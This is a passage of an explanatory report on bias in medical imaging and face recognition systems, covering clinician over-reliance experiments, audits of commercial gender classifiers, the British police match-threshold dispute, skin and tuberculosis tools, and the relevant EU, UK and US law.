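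Each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from an ordinary model and three from a model the researchers had built to rely on an irrelevant feature. For example, one such model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray the model had used.

Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heatmaps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with heatmaps. The heatmaps recovered only about two points of the loss (95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better).

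The researchers had meant the heatmaps to be easy to interpret, and the heatmaps highlighted areas unrelated to the disease, such as those showing low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the predictions. Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients did not have. With the age-based model, older patients would get antibiotics they did not need because of such errors.

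This is a good reason to remove a shortcut before doctors see a model's output. But the researchers designed the biased models to be badly wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how much patients would gain if a developer removed a milder shortcut. The accuracy figures also combine all patients, so they don't show how much the gap between older and younger patients grew. And the clinicians were answering an online survey, where mistakes have no consequences.

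Other kinds of explanation have not done much better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. A model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the relevant pixels raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant.

Written explanations can make people trust a model too much. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with the public, correct predictions raised accuracy by 8.6 points without an explanation and 13.4 points with one from a language model, while wrong predictions lowered it by 14.6 points without an explanation and 21.1 points with one. Wrong advice hardly affected the primary-care physicians, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their expertise. However, only 12% of the physicians' own diagnoses were right, so wrong advice could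 not have lowered their accuracy by much.

The order of the steps may matter too. Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's, because people who saw the model's first tended to defer to it more. This effect was not significant among the public, and the order made no difference to final accuracy. But asking for the doctor's diagnosis first also lets the hospital record how often doctors switch to right and wrong answers for each group of patients, and so find out whether they follow an equally accurate model less often for some groups.

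### Withholding doubtful predictions

Another way to protect doctors from a model's mistakes is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. Developers usually assume that a doctor who gets no prediction will decide as if there were no model. Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption in 2025 with 259 clinicians, who again assessed patients with respiratory failure and chose their treatment. Some clinicians saw all the model's predictions. For others, a message saying that the model deferred to them replaced every wrong prediction and a few correct ones.

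The table shows their decisions on the conditions for which the system would withhold a prediction.

| | Correct decisions | Needed treatment not given | Unneeded treatment given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the increase in unneeded treatment but not the increase in missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, although they had to confirm beforehand that it was not one. The share of missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice and by 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the two groups also differed in age, sex and profession.

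Withholding predictions could create a gap in missed treatment between groups of patients, though Jabbour and colleagues did not compare groups. A model trained on few images of dark skin may make low-confidence predictions more often for patients with dark skin. Suppose it withholds its prediction for 10% of sick patients with light skin and 30% of those with dark skin. If each withheld prediction raises the chance of missed treatment by 11 percentage points, as in their experiment, the overall rate of missed treatment rises by 1.1 points for light skin and 3.3 points for dark skin. A developer who checked only the predictions the model gave would not see this difference.

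## What is known from image systems in use

A search of evaluations of face recognition, skin-image tools and chest X-ray software found no study that corrected an image model in use and compared what happened to people in each protected group before and after. Researchers would need such a study to find out whether debiasing leads to fairer decisions. The nearest cases are audits of commercial products, official tests of police software and a few corrections whose effects on people nobody measured.

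### Commercial gender classifiers

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of the darker-skinned women.

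Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after all three companies had released new versions. They also added two companies.

| Company | Darker-skinned women misclassified, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | – | 22.5% |
| Amazon | – | 31.4% |

The three companies named in the first audit had improved greatly, while Amazon and Kairos had error rates close to those the three had before. This suggests that the publicity led to the corrections. The three companies' overall error rates also fell, by six to eight percentage points, so the improvement did not come from levelling down. But both audits used the same photographs, so the companies knew what kind of test to prepare for, and the gains may have been smaller on other pictures.

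The audits did not establish why the programs had failed. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar and colleagues looked for a cause. Changing the skin tone in a picture made little difference, and the gap remained when they cropped out the hair. Their evidence pointed to differences in the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks. They also found that classifiers treated lip and eye make-up as a strong sign that a face was a woman's, a shortcut that fails for women who wear none. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the new versions relied less on make-up or had simply learned from more photographs of darker-skinned women.

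The audits also could not show how the errors had affected people, because the companies sold the programs to other businesses, which used them for their own purposes. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would stop offering gender classification.

### Twitter's automatic cropping

Twitter used to crop large photographs to fit its timeline. A network trained on records of where people look in pictures scored each point in a photograph, and the program cropped it around the highest-scoring point. In 2020, users complained that when a picture contained a white face and a Black face, the preview tended to show the white one.

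Twitter researchers Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra tested the company's cropping program in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021) by combining portraits of two people and recording which face the program chose. The choices departed from demographic parity by 8% in favour of women over men and by 4% in favour of white people over Black people. The racial difference was 7% among women and 2% among men.

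"Image Cropping on Twitter" explains how a crop can exaggerate a small difference in scores. If one face scores 0.51 and the other 0.50, the program shows the first and cuts out the second, just as it would if the scores were 0.9 and 0.1. If a network scores one group only slightly higher, the program could therefore choose that group nearly every time. Retraining might narrow the difference in scores, but the program would still have to pick one face.

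In May 2021 Twitter began showing photographs with standard proportions in full on phones, rather than debiasing the network that cropped them, so the person posting a picture decided what others saw. Later that year the company offered prizes for finding further biases in the old network, and the winning entry showed that it was also biased towards faces that looked slim and young. Dropping the crop dealt with these biases too, whereas correcting the network only for race and sex might have left them in place.

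### How face recognition differs from classification

The cases that matter most for people's liberty involve face recognition, which estimates whether two photographs show the same person rather than assigning labels such as "blond" or "pneumonia". A network turns each face into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists similar for photographs of the same person and different for photographs of different people. In a police search, according to the British Parliament's science office, POST, the system compares a picture of an unknown suspect with a database of known people and lists the most similar images for an operator to check.

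Let $s(x, x_j)$ be the similarity between the suspect's picture $x$ and database image $x_j$, and let $t$ be the lowest similarity that counts as a possible match. A search can fail by leaving out the right person, or by listing someone when the right person is not in the database at all. The probability of the second error is

$$\Pr\{\max_j s(x, x_j) > t \mid \text{the person is not in the database}\}$$

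This false-match rate depends on the size of the database, which has no counterpart in classification. If every comparison has the same small chance $p$ of a false match, independently of the others, the rate for a database of $N$ images is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

Under this assumption, a rate of 1% with 180,000 images becomes about 65% with 19 million. The estimate is rough because real comparisons aren't independent, but a test on a small database can understate the number of false matches in a large one.

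Methods such as GroupDRO don't transfer directly to face matching, because there are no groups defined by label and attribute to rebalance. But some of the same problems occur. A single threshold can produce different error rates across groups if one group's faces get higher similarity scores, and blurred camera footage differs from the photographs used in a test. A reviewer also has to decide how far to trust the result.

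### The official test of British police searches

British police use facial recognition software to search about 19 million custody photographs. They run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an official test of the software. The National Physical Laboratory ran the test, described in its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), using photographs of 401 volunteers, most of them from acting agencies. The laboratory searched for them in a database of about 180,000 custody images with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people.

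With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But such a search lists somebody even when the right person is absent, so the laboratory also tested thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9.

| Group | False-match rate at 0.8 | Right person found at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false-match rate was also higher for women (3.8%) than for men (1.5%). The gap was wider among Black people, at 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. An audit by race alone would have made the problem appear to affect Black people in general, when it mainly affected Black women.

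The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a parliamentary committee's letter to the Home Secretary, repeats the claim that false matches are 100 times as likely for Asian faces as for white ones. That ratio is very imprecise, because white volunteers account for roughly 1,600 of the searches, and their 0.04% rate is no more than about one false match. Each volunteer supplied about ten photographs, so six women whose pictures all produced false matches would be enough to explain the 9.9% rate for Black women. The differences between the ethnic groups were statistically significant, but their exact size is uncertain.

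At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches in any group. Equal false-positive rates satisfy half of equalized odds, but the software still found 98% of the Asian volunteers and only 87% of the Black ones. A stricter threshold therefore protects innocent people in every group, but the police remain less likely to identify a Black suspect or missing person than an Asian one.

The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false match affects somebody in the database, who may come under investigation, rather than the person in the suspect's picture. Each group's risk depends on the software's error rates and on whose pictures the police submit. Even software with equal error rates across groups would list more innocent Black people if it tended to confuse people of the same race and police searched disproportionately for Black suspects.

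### Hairstyles and the gap between women and men

In *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy Explained by Hairstyles, Makeup, and Facial Morphology*, Albiero and colleagues examined whether hairstyles explain why face recognition is usually less accurate for women. They separated failures to match two pictures of the same woman from false matches between pictures of two different women. Women's hair covers part of the face more often than men's. When the researchers selected test pictures with the same amount of face visible for both sexes, women no longer had a higher rate of missed matches. When they also balanced the pictures for make-up, women had a lower rate than men.

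False matches had a different explanation. Even after this selection, pictures of two different women tended to be more alike than pictures of two different men. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022), by Bhatta and colleagues, adds that beards and moustaches make men look less alike. When the researchers balanced how hair covered the face, most of the gap between women and men disappeared for two recognition programs, for both white people and African Americans.

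Hair therefore seems to account for much of the gap by hiding information that the program needs. This is different from a classifier using long hair as a shortcut for "woman", because no change to training can recover what a picture doesn't show. Police can ask people to move their hair aside for a custody photograph, but not for a security camera. These studies also don't explain why false matches in the British test were so much more common for Black women than for Black men.

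### The dispute over the match threshold

Police chiefs learned of these differences in September 2024, more than a year before the public did, according to *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a December 2025 investigation by Wilding and Boffey. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The change had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is 3,500 searches with a lead instead of 14,000.

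Whether the police were right to object depends on how many of the lost leads were correct. In the laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.9 removed only 8% of the true matches. If the same was true of street footage, most of the lost leads must have been wrong, and the police lost little. But street footage is often blurred or taken from a bad angle, which lowers the scores of true matches too. The police could have found out by having operators check a sample of the lost leads, but no such check seems to have been published.

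A higher threshold mainly harms victims of crimes that stay unsolved. It protects innocent people in the database, especially those in the groups with the most false matches. Because some people gain, this isn't levelling down.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. It must be lower than 0.9, because the Home Office put the chance of finding the right person at the operational setting at over 99%, and the test figure at 0.9 was 91.9%. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a seller of face-comparison software that cites police inspectors, reports that British police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match. That is far above the 14% that the raised threshold produced, though the inspectors' count may cover other systems as well.

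The policing minister Sarah Jones (2026) said in a written answer, *Police*, that one chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, weighing fairness against the need to find true matches. The Home Office issues no guidance on the threshold.

#### The replacement software

The government's remedy is a new algorithm from another company, Idemia. The Home Office expected it to be in use in 2026, but according to its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, forces can start using it in 2027. So the police were presumably still using the old software more than two years after their chiefs learned of the bias.

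The November announcement describes the new algorithm as "without bias". In March, Jones had said only that the police could use it at settings with no statistically significant bias. The old software also had no false matches at a setting of 0.9, so a good setting helps little if the police choose a different one. The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked whether forces would have to use the settings that passed the test.

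Newer software can reduce errors considerably. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reports in *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* that later versions of the old supplier's software made clear gains. But better software doesn't necessarily bring equal error rates. CaraComp cites a finding that the most accurate system in March 2025 still produced false matches 358 times as often for West African women older than 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. A ratio this large can occur even when both groups have low error rates, so judging the harm requires the rates themselves.

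### What officers do with a match

The Home Office argues that trained people protect the public from the software's bias. An operator compares the faces, an investigator reviews the match, and both must look for other evidence before anyone acts. Police inspectors examined these checks in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of a newspaper report, the inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead, and some acted without enough further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Users had also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

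This is real-world evidence that human reviewers do not reliably filter out a model's errors, which the experiments with clinicians could only suggest. It doesn't show whether officers trust matches more readily for some groups than for others.

Nobody knows how many people these errors have harmed. Wilding and Boffey report that police documents from November 2025 recorded no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but the documents also gave no count of people questioned by mistake. In its letter of March 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights mentions allegations that the police had arrested men from ethnic minorities because of recognition errors, including an Asian man arrested for a burglary 100 miles away. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented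 wrongful arrests by March 2026. One woman was eight months pregnant when she was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the suspect on video was not pregnant.

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and its staff confronted or searched customers because of false matches. Regulators noted more false matches in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities, and they banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

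#### A correction during use

The closest case to a before-and-after comparison is Essex Police's use of live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. The force stopped using it in early 2026 after a study found that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black people correctly than people of other ethnicities. In March, the force said that an update to the algorithm had probably fixed this and that it was ready to resume, according to Sky News' *Facial recognition to be 'rolled out' across UK* (2026).

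The gap here was in true positives, so the system was more likely to identify wanted Black people than wanted white people. A developer who checked only false alarms would have missed this gap, because false alarms were extremely rare. The Essex case includes a measured gap, a correction and a return to use, but it is not yet a proper study because it lacks published figures by ethnicity from after the update.

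#### Who gets scanned

Correcting the software does not change how officers choose people to scan. South Wales Police can photograph someone with a phone and compare the face with police records. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) reports that the force scanned 257 adults and 14 children in 2025. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those selected, compared with about 7% of the local population and 11% of people arrested there. With only 271 scans, the percentage is a little uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

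Even if the software had the same false-match rate for everyone, an innocent person from an ethnic minority in South Wales would be more likely to be falsely matched, because officers scan people from minorities more often. Suppose the rate is 1% for everybody, and officers scan 40 in every 100,000 people from minorities but 10 in every 100,000 white people. The risk of a false match is then four times as high for people from minorities, even though the software satisfies equalized odds.

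#### Monitoring after deployment

The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) says that Britain's data protection regulator had not been told about the bias in the national database, despite regular contact with the Home Office. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners concluded that the police had used the technology without adequate safeguards. The regulator later audited five forces and found that their compliance with data protection law was inconsistent and needed significant improvement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

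To monitor these systems usefully, a force would record for each match the threshold, the group of the person listed, whether the operator accepted the match, what the officers did next and whether the match was correct. It could then calculate how often innocent people in each group were listed, questioned and arrested. CaraComp reports that the inspectors found forces do not always record their searches, so the absence of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence that few occurred. The Home Office credits fixed cameras in Croydon with 173 arrests in about six months, but that total doesn't show how often innocent people in each group were affected.

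### Skin and chest X-ray tools

In health care, evaluations that compare how programs perform across skin tones mostly test them on sets of images and do not follow patients. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Dowie, 2025) reviewed eight such studies, most of which found lower accuracy on darker skin. Several of the studies evaluated products that people can use, but their results are hard to compare.

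- Skin Image Search, an app tested in Uganda, was right for 17% of patients with the darkest skin. Its developers had reported 69.9% for lighter skin, but on different pictures and probably different diseases. The app was right for 80% of dermatitis cases and none of the fungal infections, so the mix of diseases could account for much of the gap.
- A program from the company Triage reached 86.5% on medium to dark skin. Only 11% of the pictures showed a malignant condition, so this says little about cancer, where mistakes are most dangerous.
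- ChatGPT-4o detected all the melanomas on the lightest skin, 29% on medium skin and 43% on the darkest. The confidence intervals are so wide (57 to 100% for the lightest skin) that each figure must come from only about five to seven melanomas.

Many evaluations don't consider skin tone. Dowie cites a review of 232 studies of skin-cancer programs. Only about three of those studies (1.3%) described the patients' skin type.

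The most encouraging correction in Dowie's review used better data. Daneshjou and colleagues collected pictures of varied skin tones with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. Programs trained on these pictures improved on both light and dark skin, so the gap between them narrowed without levelling down. But the improvement was measured on test pictures, and whether a patient with dark skin gets an earlier biopsy also depends on the clinic.

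#### Chest X-rays of former miners

Programs that look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays are in wide use, and the World Health Organization endorses them for screening in place of human readers. Former gold miners in southern Africa are a hard test for these programs because many have silicosis, lung scarring caused by dust, which can look like tuberculosis or hide it. The diagnosis determines a miner's treatment and whether he can claim compensation.

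Terespolsky, Yassi and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for Local AI Development*, report that existing programs separated tuberculosis or silicosis from normal lungs with an AUC above 0.90, and above 0.98 for the best one. When the programs had to find tuberculosis among patients who might have either disease or both, the best AUC fell to 0.81. Published accuracy on ordinary patients is therefore a poor guide to how reliable a miner's result is. In a general South African population, several programs also did worse for people over 55 and for those who had had tuberculosis before.

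The researchers also examined how one public model represented about 2,000 X-rays of miners. The model separated sick from healthy people in an international collection but grouped nearly all the miners together. It placed miners without tuberculosis closer to foreign patients with the disease than to foreign patients without it. A model like this may produce many false alarms among miners. However, the evidence is a two-dimensional map of the model's features, and such maps can distort distances.

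Another of their comparisons shows that an accurate model can still rely on a shortcut. Three models detected nodules in an international collection of X-rays with accuracies of 80.1%, 80.2% and 95.5%. In the example X-rays, the second model focused on the nodule, while the most accurate one focused on a letter "J" in the corner. A health service that chose by accuracy would have bought the model that relied on the letter. One example per model doesn't prove that the models generally behave this way, but it gives a buyer good reason to test whether the model relies on the letter before using it.

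Terespolsky and colleagues recommend that public institutions develop such tools locally, because local experts know which diseases occur together and local X-rays show them. This would address the shortage of silicosis examples in training data. Removing the letter "J" could not, because a model trained on few such examples has no good feature to use instead. The researchers have not yet shown that a locally built tool gives miners better diagnoses or fairer compensation.

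### What the law requires

Under European, British and American law, an organisation's liability depends on how it treated people, what effects its practices had and whether it took reasonable care. No general rule in these jurisdictions requires a developer to remove spurious correlations or satisfy a particular fairness measure.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of "high-risk" systems to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Developers must also monitor these systems once they are in use. The high-risk category covers many police uses of face recognition and most AI in medical devices that need outside approval. The Act sets no limit on how large a gap between groups can be.

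These duties were to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk uses and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, so the original dates may not hold.

To measure a gap between racial groups, a developer needs to know people's race, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data if finding and correcting bias strictly requires it and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. Sex and age are not in the sensitive category, so a developer can usually check for gaps between women and men more easily than between racial groups.

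#### Britain

The Equality Act 2010 prohibits direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. A single match threshold that produces more false matches for Black women could be indirect discrimination. The police would then have to show that the leads justify the disadvantage, so the missing figures on lost leads matter.

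Setting a separate threshold for each race might equalise the error rates, but it would treat people differently because of race, which British law rarely allows anyone to justify. The measure that makes outcomes most equal can therefore carry the greatest legal risk.

Public bodies must also consider how their work affects equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty because the force had never properly checked whether its live face recognition was biased by race or sex, even though there was no proof that it was. Jones (2025) told Parliament in an earlier answer that the Home Office had commissioned the laboratory's test of the national database so that forces could check they were meeting the same duty.

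The government now plans a specific law that would require independent tests for bias by age, gender and race, and create a watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a police force from using a system. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) extends the plan to other public bodies. Professor William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics, welcomed the plan in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he noted that it did not settle who would judge whether a system works acceptably, or whether the watchdog would have enough money. On 17 November 2026 he was still waiting for the government to put the bill before Parliament.

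#### The United States

American law similarly distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice harms one group more without sufficient justification. Employment law covers both, but a claim that the police violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection requires proof of intent. A person wrongly arrested because of biased software would struggle to prove intent.

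In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order can't repeal laws passed by Congress, so people can still sue where a statute allows it, but they can expect less help from the government. The ban on Rite Aid rested on consumer protection law, which prohibits unfair business practices, so the Federal Trade Commission could act on the company's failure to take reasonable precautions without proving discrimination.
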